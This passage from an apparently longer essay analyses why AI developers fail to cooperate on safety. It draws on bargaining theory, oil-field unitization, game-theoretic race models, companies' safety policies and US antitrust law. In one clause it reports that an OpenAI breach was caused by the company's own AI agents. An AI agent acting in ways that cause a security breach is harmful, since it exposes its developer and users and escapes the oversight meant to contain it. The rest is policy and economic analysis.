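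Myerson and Satterthwaite studied a case where the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Trade is worthwhile half the time, when the buyer's value is higher. They compared the best possible result with a simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied, in which the buyer and seller each name a price in secret and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the game's linear equilibrium, each side's price rises in a straight line with its value, and neither side can do better by changing strategy. A seller with value *s* asks for ⅔*s* + ¼, and a buyer with value *v* offers ⅔*v* + 1/12.

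If we stretch the scale to run from $0 to $100, a seller who values the object at $40 asks for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers about $48. They don't trade, and a gain of $20 is lost. Setting the offer at least equal to the asking price and rearranging gives

*v* − *s* ≥ ¼,

so they trade only when the object is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller.

All the possible pairs of values form a square with sides of length 1. Trade is worthwhile in the half of the square where *v* is greater than *s*, but it takes place only in a smaller triangle, whose two equal sides are ¾ long. The triangle's area is (¾)² ÷ 2 = 9/32, so the parties trade about 28% of the time instead of 50%.

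The loss in value is smaller. Let *d* be the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's. A gap of *d* has probability density 1 − *d*, so the average gain if every worthwhile trade took place would be

∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6.

Starting the same integral at ¼ gives 9/64, the average gain from the trades that take place. This is 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gain of 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other bargaining game can achieve a higher average gain in this case if the parties are free to walk away and nobody subsidises them.

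The parties miss nearly half of the worthwhile trades but lose only about a sixth of the value, because the trades they miss are the ones with the least to gain. Private information therefore better explains why two parties fail to adopt a slightly beneficial practice than why they fail to adopt a hugely beneficial one. The theorem also requires that the ranges of possible values to the buyer and seller overlap. If everyone knew that the object was worth less than $40 to the seller and more than $60 to the buyer, they could fix the price at $50 and trade every time. So if a practice would obviously benefit both sides of a two-party deal, the theorem can't explain its absence. But agreements among many parties can fail even when the gains are very large, as happened with American oil.

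### Oil fields that nobody could agree to share

An oil field in the United States usually lies under land with many owners, each of whom can lease drilling rights to a different company. Under the rule of capture, the oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. Oil moves underground, so a company that waits may lose the oil beneath its lease to a neighbour's wells. The companies therefore drill too many wells and pump too fast.

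This wastes oil as well as money. In many fields, the oil contains dissolved natural gas under pressure, which keeps the oil fluid and pushes it towards the wells. If companies pump too quickly, the pressure falls and the gas comes out of the oil and escapes. The oil left behind is thicker and may stay in the rock for good. In the Kelly-Snyder field in Texas, the pressure fell by 46% between 1947 and 1952.

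The obvious solution is unitization, in which the companies let one operator run the whole field and divide the profits. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, cite 1940s estimates from the trade journal *Oil Weekly* that early unitization could recover two to five times as much oil as unrestrained pumping from fields driven by dissolved gas. The estimates cover one kind of field and are not measurements, but there is other evidence of large gains. On the Slaughter field in Texas, where the companies could agree only on 28 separate units, they drilled 427 wells along the boundaries to stop oil from moving between units. These wells cost more than $150 million and were not needed to produce oil.

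Yet in 1975, only 38% of Oklahoma's oil and 20% of Texas's came from fields run as a single unit. In Wyoming, where most of the land was federal, the figure was 82%.

#### Why the talks failed

Companies mostly agreed that unitization was worthwhile, but not on how to divide the profits. Each company's share was supposed to reflect what its lease would contribute. They had to set the shares permanently before the operator took over, because nobody could tell which lease the oil had come from once the operator had closed some wells and used others to pump water or gas into the ground.

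The value of a lease depended on the rock and oil beneath it, which companies could observe only where they had drilled. Their engineers had to guess what lay between the wells, and different methods produced very different results. On the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity (how much space it has for oil) differed by 60% to 100%, which helped delay an agreement for nine years. Companies also had records of their own wells that others couldn't check and had little reason to trust.

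A company that privately thought the official estimate of its lease was too high was happy to join. One that thought the estimate was too low had reason to wait for new production figures to prove it right. The others could have offered reluctant companies extra money, but then every company would have claimed that its lease was worth more than the estimate. *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, a laboratory experiment modelled on these negotiations, also found that imperfect information undermined agreement.

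Large companies with leases across a field were more willing to join an agreement, since they would share in most of the benefits and a good deal on one lease could offset a poor deal on another. A small company with a single rich lease bore little of the damage that its delay caused. Disagreements shrank as a field aged and its remaining oil became easier to estimate. Companies therefore tended to agree late, after they had lost much of what they could have saved.

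#### Three sets of rules

Libecap and Wiggins compared the results under three sets of rules. The production shares include only units that covered a whole field.

| | When companies could form a unit | Consent needed | Share of oil, 1948 | Share of oil, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | During exploration | A majority | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After development | 63%, weighted by acreage (85% before 1951) | 9% | 38% |
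| Texas | After development | Everyone | 0% | 20% |

On federal land, companies usually agreed to form a unit within about six months of identifying a promising area, before anyone knew where the oil was. They could use a simple rule, such as dividing profits by acreage, because nobody knew whom it would favour. The agreement also adjusted the shares when drilling showed that more land contained oil, so that its leaseholders began to receive profits too. The government encouraged companies to join by extending their leases and exempting the land from its limit on how much each company could hold.

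Oklahoma's companies had to wait until they had developed the field, by which time they knew enough to disagree. But once companies holding 63% of the acreage supported a unit, the state could force the rest to join. In 134 of 261 Oklahoma units that Libecap and Wiggins sampled, approval had fallen short of 100%. Many of those units might never have formed in Texas, where one company could block an agreement covering the whole field. Texas companies often settled for units covering part of a field, as on the Slaughter field. (The zero for 1948 is partly due to competition law, which in effect prohibited unitization in Texas until 1949.)

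Libecap and Wiggins also adjusted for the average output of the fields in each state and how depleted they were. In 1975, Wyoming's share was still 59 percentage points higher than it would have been under Texas's rules, and Oklahoma's was 14 points higher.

These figures can't be taken entirely at face value, because the states' rules weren't set at random. In Texas and Oklahoma, production quotas favoured small companies, which could often drill more wells per acre than large ones. A one-acre lot in Kilgore, Texas, had 27 producing wells. Small companies had a lot to lose from unitization, so they opposed both private agreements and laws that would have forced them to join. In Texas, where they were especially numerous, they blocked compulsory unitization for decades. Texas might therefore have had fewer units than Oklahoma even with the same law, and the statistical adjustment doesn't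 account for the number of small companies.

The evidence that timing mattered is better, because Libecap and Wiggins could compare fields within Wyoming. On older federal fields, where companies had started production before trying to form a unit, negotiations were long and often failed, as they did in Texas and Oklahoma. These companies dealt with the same federal agency as companies on newer fields and could get the same exemption from the acreage limit. Drillers discovered Salt Creek, the state's largest field, in 1917, but it did not become a unit until 1939.

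There is also evidence that compulsion could be profitable. Soon after Oklahoma passed its law, the state used it to unitize the West Cement Medrano field over the objections of some companies. By 1951 the field was producing 70,000 barrels a day more than it otherwise would have, and the extra oil was worth $180,000 a day. The operator had only closed the wells that released the most gas and pumped the gas back into the ground.

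Forcing companies to join a unit isn't always an improvement. Smith and Libecap (2001) showed in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* that when a field contains both oil and gas, there may be no way of running it as a unit that leaves every company at least as well off as some other arrangement would. A company that refuses to join such a unit may be protecting itself from a real loss rather than bargaining for a larger share. Even in an ordinary oil field, a small Texas producer with a generous quota might well have lost from a unit that divided profits by acreage, unless the others compensated it.

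### From oil companies to AI developers

AI developers could easily run into the same kind of dispute. Suppose they all want to slow down, and somebody proposes that each reduce the computing it uses for training by a fifth. A company about to overtake its rivals would give up more than one that was already struggling. The companies could try to adjust the cuts accordingly, but each would know more about its own research than the others did, and would have good reason to exaggerate how much it would lose from the delay. There seems to be no public evidence that talks between AI developers have broken down for this reason, so the comparison with oil is only a reason to look for the problem.

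The experience in Wyoming suggests that developers should agree on rules before they know which of them the rules will hurt. It is partly too late for this, since everyone already has a fair idea of which companies lead. But the lead can change, and nobody can be sure which company will first build a model with a particular dangerous ability. Developers could agree now on what that company must do, such as delay release until outsiders have tested its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe conditional safeguards of this kind, known as "if-then" commitments, but as policies that individual companies adopt, not as a contract between them. Without a contract, the first company to build such a model can change its mind, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

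Oklahoma's rule would be harder to copy. A majority of AI companies can't compel the others to join an agreement unless a law allows it, and the companies that had refused to sign would probably lobby against such a law, as small oil producers did in Texas. Libecap and Wiggins concluded that when private agreements fail because some companies would lose, the same companies may prevent the government from intervening.

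In some ways, AI developers should find it easier to agree than oil companies did. The East Texas field had about 1,000 companies within three years of its discovery, while only a handful of developers make the most advanced AI models. A smaller group has fewer shares to negotiate and is easier to monitor. But each company's participation also matters more. Oil companies could leave out a few small leases and still run most of a field as a unit, whereas a slowdown that leaves out one leading developer may simply put that developer ahead.

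AI developers would also find it harder to keep an agreement. Members of an oil unit put a single operator in charge of the wells and shared the profits, which left them little opportunity or reason to cheat. AI developers that agreed to slow down would still have their own researchers, computers and customers, and would still compete with each other. Any company that secretly continued at full speed could keep the extra profit.

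The benefits of AI safety practices are also harder to establish than those of running an oil field as a unit. Engineers had good reason to expect that unitization would produce more oil, and they could measure the output afterwards. AI companies are often unsure whether a safety practice works. If it does, much of the benefit goes to people outside the industry, whereas the companies and landowners involved in unitization received most of the gains.

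## Competition and waiting for others to move first

Before adopting a safety practice, an AI developer has to consider how many customers and staff it would lose if its rivals didn't do the same.

Suppose two developers are considering outside testing. Testing costs a developer 2 and benefits each of them by 2, because a scandal at one would also hurt the other. It also delays the model by a few weeks. If only one developer tests, it loses business worth 6 to its rival during the delay. If both test, both are late and neither takes customers from the other. The table shows what one developer gets.

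| | Its rival tests | Its rival doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 2 | −6 |
| It doesn't test | 8 | 0 |

A developer that tests alone pays 2 for the test, gets 2 back and loses 6 in business to its rival. The rival gains 8, which is that business plus its own benefit of 2 from the test. The developer would correctly count testing as costing 8 and bringing in 2. For the two companies combined, testing costs 2 and brings in 4, so together they are 2 better off even if the loss ruins the developer that tested.

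A cautious developer can also lose researchers to a competitor that will let them train larger models sooner.

Developers' honest estimates of what a practice would cost can therefore be misleading. If each of these two developers says that testing would cost it 8, the total appears to be 16, but if both test, the total is 4.

The losses rarely cancel completely. Some customers will buy nothing while they wait and go without a better model for those weeks. A third developer that doesn't test could also take customers from the other two. Their loss then cancels only if we count the third developer's profits, and a government may not want to count them if that developer is foreign.

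### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The table shows a prisoner's dilemma. A developer is 6 better off not testing, whatever its rival does. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will test can still get 8 by not testing, compared with 2 by testing.

Changing one number turns this into an assurance game. Suppose that a developer that holds out after its rival has started testing suffers a penalty of 8, perhaps because its insurer raises the premium or legislators single it out. Staying out then pays 0 whatever the rival does. A developer that expects its rival to test would rather test too, and get 2. A developer that expects its rival not to test would rather stay out than lose 6. Both outcomes are stable, since neither developer gains by being the only one to change. (The game's other name, the stag hunt, comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters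 can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare.)

Developers may fail to test in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Only the prisoner's dilemma calls for an agreement with penalties, because in an assurance game developers will test if they have good reason to expect each other to do so.

Repetition can turn the first game into something like the second. Suppose the two developers face the original table with every new model, and each tests until the other skips testing, then never tests again. A developer that keeps testing gets 2 per model. One that skips testing gets 8 once and nothing afterwards. Testing is the better choice if the developer expects the contest to last more than four models on average, counting the current one, and doesn't know which model will be the last. It also has to believe that its rival would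 notice skipped tests. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that very rapid progress would weaken this incentive, because a developer that expects the next model to settle the race has little reason to fear retaliation over later ones.

### How confident a developer has to be

Even in an assurance game, developers may need to be very sure of each other. Suppose a practice pays each developer 2 if everyone adopts it, adopting it under any other circumstances loses 6, and staying out pays 0. If a developer thinks there is a probability *p* that all the others will adopt, it should adopt only if

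2*p* − 6(1 − *p*) > 0,

so *p* must be above 75%.

This condition is hard to meet with four rivals. If the developer treats their decisions as independent, it has to think each rival is about 93% likely to adopt, because 0.93⁴ is about 0.75. If it puts each at 90%, the chance that all four adopt is only 66%, so it should wait even though it thinks each rival is very likely to adopt.

The decisions are unlikely to be independent, because developers watch each other and respond to the same events. If all four rivals would respond in the same way to a public announcement, a 75% chance that they follow it is enough. If the practice were still worthwhile when one rival did not adopt it, the developer would need only about 76% confidence in each, even if the rivals decided independently.

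The developers also need to know whether the others are willing. All five might privately want to adopt a practice but wait because each assumes the others are reluctant. Askell and colleagues think common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation. The 2023 survey of experts was a step toward such knowledge, though it didn't bind any company.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

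Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out the general version of this calculation. Let *a* be what a developer gets if both it and its rival adopt, *b* if it adopts alone, *c* if only its rival adopts, and *d* if neither does. It should adopt if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

When adopting is better than staying out alone (*a* > *c*) and adopting alone is worse than nobody adopting (*b* < *d*), this gives a threshold of

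*p* > (*d* − *b*) / [(*d* − *b*) + (*a* − *c*)].

Each of the five terms corresponds to one of their five factors. The table's last column shows how far the 75% threshold falls when one payoff in the example changes by 2 in the helpful direction.

| Factor | What it means | Threshold after a change of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust (*p*) | Others seem more likely to adopt | 75%, but easier to reach |
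| Shared upside (*a*) | Adopting together pays more | 60% |
| Low exposure (*b*) | Adopting alone costs less | 67% |
| Low advantage (*c*) | Staying out alone pays less | 60% |
| Shared downside (*d*) | Nobody adopting is worse for everyone | 67% |

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives examples from other industries. When the European Union required lead-free solder, electronics makers that complied had little to fear from competitors that didn't, because those competitors couldn't sell there (low exposure). A company that departs from the USB standard gains little, because its plugs won't fit most devices (low advantage). After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up and paid for a body to inspect its plants, because another accident could have hurt every operator (shared downside).

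Much of the adoption in the solder example was due to the law, which probably helped in the nuclear one too. Askell and colleagues note that observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary scheme. They suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear programme and can impose real penalties. They also argue that regulation, liability and customers have made carelessness expensive for drug companies, even though these companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early. In their view, this keeps competition from pushing safety below a level that most people accept.

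The analysis depends on coming first being a real advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies have found that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. If that is true in AI, a developer that delays alone may lose much less than it fears. Askell and colleagues also treat adoption as all or nothing, though companies can take more or less care.

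### A race with degrees of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

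A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They calculated it for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Setting *μ* = 2 in their formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

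| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = ½ | 5 teams, *e* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Reducing enmity between teams always makes the race safer, while adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. Surprisingly, teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own.

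Knowledge can be dangerous in a close race. Suppose *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.25 ahead in capability. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can overtake it by choosing just under 0.35. That gives the second team nearly a 35% chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.25, so that its rival could overtake only by taking no precautions. The leader then wins, but with a 75% chance of disaster. If neither team had known how close the race was, neither would have had such a strong reason to cut safety.

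There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With *e* = ½ and *μ* raised to 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. When *μ* and *e* are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

This conflicts less than it seems to with the advice of Askell and colleagues, who want developers to be more open so that they can trust each other, because the two papers are mostly about different information. A developer has less reason to cut its precautions if it knows that a rival takes them, but more reason if it knows that the rival has nearly caught up. The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, because a thorough safety report also describes what a model can do.

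The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity between AI companies or the value of *μ*. The model also has a single finish line, allows no agreements, and assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Anthropic's latest classifiers, which add about 1% to computing costs, do not fit that last assumption well. On the other hand, Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success (*e* above 1). A company that expected outsiders to bear most of the damage might behave like such a team.

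### What developers have put in their policies

Two leading developers' safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. One of them, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out the safeguards that OpenAI's models need once they reach certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. If another developer releases a system with such a capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself.

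OpenAI attached several conditions to the clause. It must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause still attracted criticism (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's stated reason for being willing to relax its safeguards is that they would reduce risk less if a rival's system had none. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could use the rival's system instead. On this reasoning, each developer's safeguards are worth more when the others have them too, as in an assurance game. The framework gives no figure for customers lost to a less careful rival, although such losses would also give OpenAI a reason to relax its safeguards.

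OpenAI may since have changed the clause, or may yet do so. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced a model with critical hacking abilities, still linked to the April 2025 version.

Anthropic changed its position more drastically. Since 2023 it had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless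 of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

It did keep some commitments that depend on its rivals, which apply to highly capable models:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that its own is safe. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
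- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, when it would be most tempted to cut corners. It acknowledged in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

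In April 2026 Anthropic revised the wording to say that it might pause in other circumstances too, which it called a clarification of what was already true. The version of 8 July keeps all three commitments and adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases they don't cover, but it does not restore the original promise.

### Willingness or excuse

A company would write clauses like these whether it wanted to adopt a practice once its rivals did or wanted to avoid the practice and blame its rivals. Readers can't tell which from the wording alone, but some details help.

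OpenAI's clause lets the company weaken its safeguards when a rival is careless, but doesn't require it to strengthen them when rivals are careful. A developer in an assurance game should also be willing to promise to match careful rivals, because it would want to adopt safeguards if the others did. Anthropic has made a promise of that kind, which is some evidence of willingness. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and the company itself decides whether it has. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to judge this.

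Anthropic also had a reason to change its policy that had little to do with waiting for others. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. A skeptic could say that Anthropic dropped its promise before keeping it had required much sacrifice. A defender could reply that withdrawing the promise openly was better than keeping it by understating the risks.

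Companies' actions when their rivals have made no matching promise are better evidence. In November 2026, two months after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" and that the company used the time to move technical staff to safety and security work. A company that was only using its rivals as an excuse would have had little reason to do this. OpenAI has also accepted a substantial expense, since its new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin.

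Neither case shows what the companies would do if a practice threatened their market position. Anthropic may have judged that a six-week delay would do it little harm, and OpenAI was responding to a breach that its own agents were responsible for. Both might still refuse to delay for a year unless their rivals did too.

### Do voluntary measures slow only the careful?

The companies that adopt an optional safety measure are likely to be the ones that were already careful. If the measure slows them down, they will lose customers to less careful companies, and the industry as a whole could become more dangerous.

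For example, suppose two developers each have half the market. The careful one causes 1 serious incident a year per million users and the careless one causes 5, an average of 3. The careful developer adopts a measure that halves its rate to 0.5, but the resulting delay drives half its customers to the careless one. With the careful developer's share down to a quarter of the market, the average rises to about 3.9. The measure would have made the industry safer only if the careful developer had lost less than about a ninth of its customers.

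So the argument is sound for a measure that drives away many customers and prevents few incidents, but much weaker for one that hardly affects the product, such as publishing test results. It also depends on the companies that don't slow down being as dangerous as the one that does. If the careful developer has the most capable model, a delay may prevent harm that its rivals' models couldn't yet cause.

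Amodei replies that careful companies can induce others to follow, which he calls a "race to the top". He says many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. If he is right, a company that adopts a practice alone gains staff instead of losing them, and its rivals adopt the practice to compete.

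Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the effect is usually good but suspects that some candidates mention the practice to appear a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He also objects that a company has to stay near the front of the race to set this example, which encourages the others to race too. The evidence for the effect is Amodei's own account, and Amodei doesn't say how many companies adopted a practice because of it or how costly the practices were. Rivals could become interested in a practice that attracts staff but still refuse one that delays their next model.

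## Whether antitrust law stops developers from agreeing

Developers that would adopt a practice only if others did too must first talk to each other, and antitrust law limits what rivals may agree to. It has hindered worthwhile agreements before, such as those between Texas oil companies until 1949. For AI developers, it is one of several transaction costs, and its size depends mostly on how likely a court is to object to the agreement.

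Suppose an agreement would be worth $60 million in total to the developers but would delay their products, costing customers $40 million. Private plaintiffs who win an American antitrust case can usually collect three times their loss, so the customers could win $120 million. If the developers think they have a 50% chance of losing, the expected damages are $60 million, which cancels their gain even before legal fees. If they put the chance at 5%, the expected damages are $6 million and the agreement is still worth signing.

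The law also makes a forbidden agreement harder to sustain, because courts won't enforce it. A developer that signs and then secretly drops out doesn't have to fear a lawsuit from the others.

### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts have long read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the two tests they use. Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain types of agreement whatever the companies' reasons, usually agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Under the rule of reason, which covers most cases, courts weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

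Both tests require an agreement, so a company that slows down on its own doesn't break Section 1, even if its rivals then slow down too, as long as the companies didn't agree to do so.

A safety motive is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it depended on competition itself being harmful. One antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the ruling arguably bars the authorities from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. The ruling is a problem for AI developers because their best argument for slowing down together is that competition makes each of them less careful.

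### Sharing warnings, setting standards and slowing down

Developers can warn each other about attacks and faulty models at fairly little legal risk. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a statement on cybersecurity that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing technical details of threats, as opposed to prices, output or business plans. The legal news site Mondaq considers this a useful model for AI companies that want to share incident reports, model weaknesses or defensive techniques.

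The antitrust risk grows if developers discussing safety also share commercial information. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared software. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the judges thought the hotels' exchange of private data on prices and occupancy could plausibly support a claim of unlawful agreement, though another court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas. If an AI developer mentions its release date while telling competitors about a dangerous fault, that could be used as evidence against it.

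Common standards carry more risk, because a company that helps to write a safety test also influences which of its competitors' models pass. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that the same test can keep out both dangerous models and competitive ones. But a 1993 federal law, since extended to standards bodies, gives some protection. Courts must judge joint research and standard-setting by the rule of reason, and participants that notify the authorities can limit any damages to the actual loss. In the example above, developers that were certain to lose in court would then pay $40 million instead of $120 million, so they would still gain from agreeing. However, the law excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products. Felstead thinks it would probably cover an agreement to design a test together, but perhaps not an agreement to pause.

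An agreement to slow down carries the most antitrust risk because it looks like an agreement to limit output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies as only a limit on output. Much of the risk depends on the agreement's details. Felstead shows this with four versions of a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

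| Version | What developers promise | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other to pause | Considerable, and perhaps per se illegal |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, to pause if any developer's model fails | Still real, but with a better case for the rule of reason |
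| Legal requirement | Nothing, because the law makes them pause | None |

The two riskiest versions are those in which developers bind themselves without government help. A voluntary pause is legal, but in a prisoner's dilemma each developer would still do better by carrying on.

### What guidance companies have

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines that included "safety zones" for collaborations they presumed harmless, such as those between companies with no more than 20% of a market, or research ventures with at least three independent competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, complained that this had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

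In February 2026 the two authorities opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and they took comments until May. They were still working on the revision in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September the Justice Department was reportedly also considering guidance on AI safety, but the Chamber's experts were still asking for such guidance in mid-November. Neither document seems to have appeared by the beginning of December.

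The withdrawal probably matters less to the leading AI developers than Ferguson suggests. Felstead doubts the old safety zones would have helped them, because they hold too much of the market and have too few independent competitors.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, stating how the department is likely to respond to a specific plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security, an online law journal, objects that the answer often takes months, which is too slow in an emergency. The delay is a problem when an attack is in progress, but much less so for an agreement on testing standards, which could take months to negotiate anyway.

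Just Security argues that fear of antitrust law deters useful cooperation. Its evidence is that American developers failed to organise a joint response to distillation by foreign companies, which trained their own models on the answers of competitors' models. Fear of prosecution may well have contributed to this failure, but it did not prevent all cooperation. Six large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, exchange safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, when no guidelines existed to reassure them about antitrust law.

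### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei acknowledged the legal problem when he called for slower development on 12 September 2026. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so.

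The two companies disagree less than these remarks suggest. Asianet Newsable reported that the talks Lehane described appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not slowing development. Amodei's proposal included possible limits on training compute, which are much closer to an agreement on output. Some requests also went beyond a narrow waiver. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

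The "moat-digging" in that headline is Ferguson's phrase. He suspects that the leading companies want regulation and an exemption to keep newcomers out. For example, a compulsory audit costing $20 million a year would be a minor expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue but could put a start-up out of business. Some smaller technology companies share the worry, according to PYMNTS, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. One of the Chamber's experts said that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

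This is a good reason to be careful about who writes the standards. But the companies' motives for asking don't affect how a court would rule on a slowdown, so they aren't evidence that the companies' legal fears are unfounded. Anthropic had also asked for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, so it did not invent the concern for this request.

Officials past and present have mostly said that existing law is enough. Stanley Woodward, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, promised a meeting to any leading developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws could deal with dangerous or untested products. But these statements are most reassuring about exchanging technical information,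 which was already the least risky kind of cooperation. None of the three said that competitors could agree on how fast to develop their models.

Officials also cannot stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed the essay (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

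The subscribers could easily lose. Public statements of support fall far short of a contract, and the subscribers also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. Legal 500 reports that a federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claim that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. Still, four customers sued the companies over little more than an essay and some replies, so a signed agreement to slow down would almost certainly attract more lawsuits.

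The lawsuit didn't stop leading AI companies from cooperating more openly. On 29 September they signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to meet regularly and set safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). They may have felt safer because the president had invited them.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

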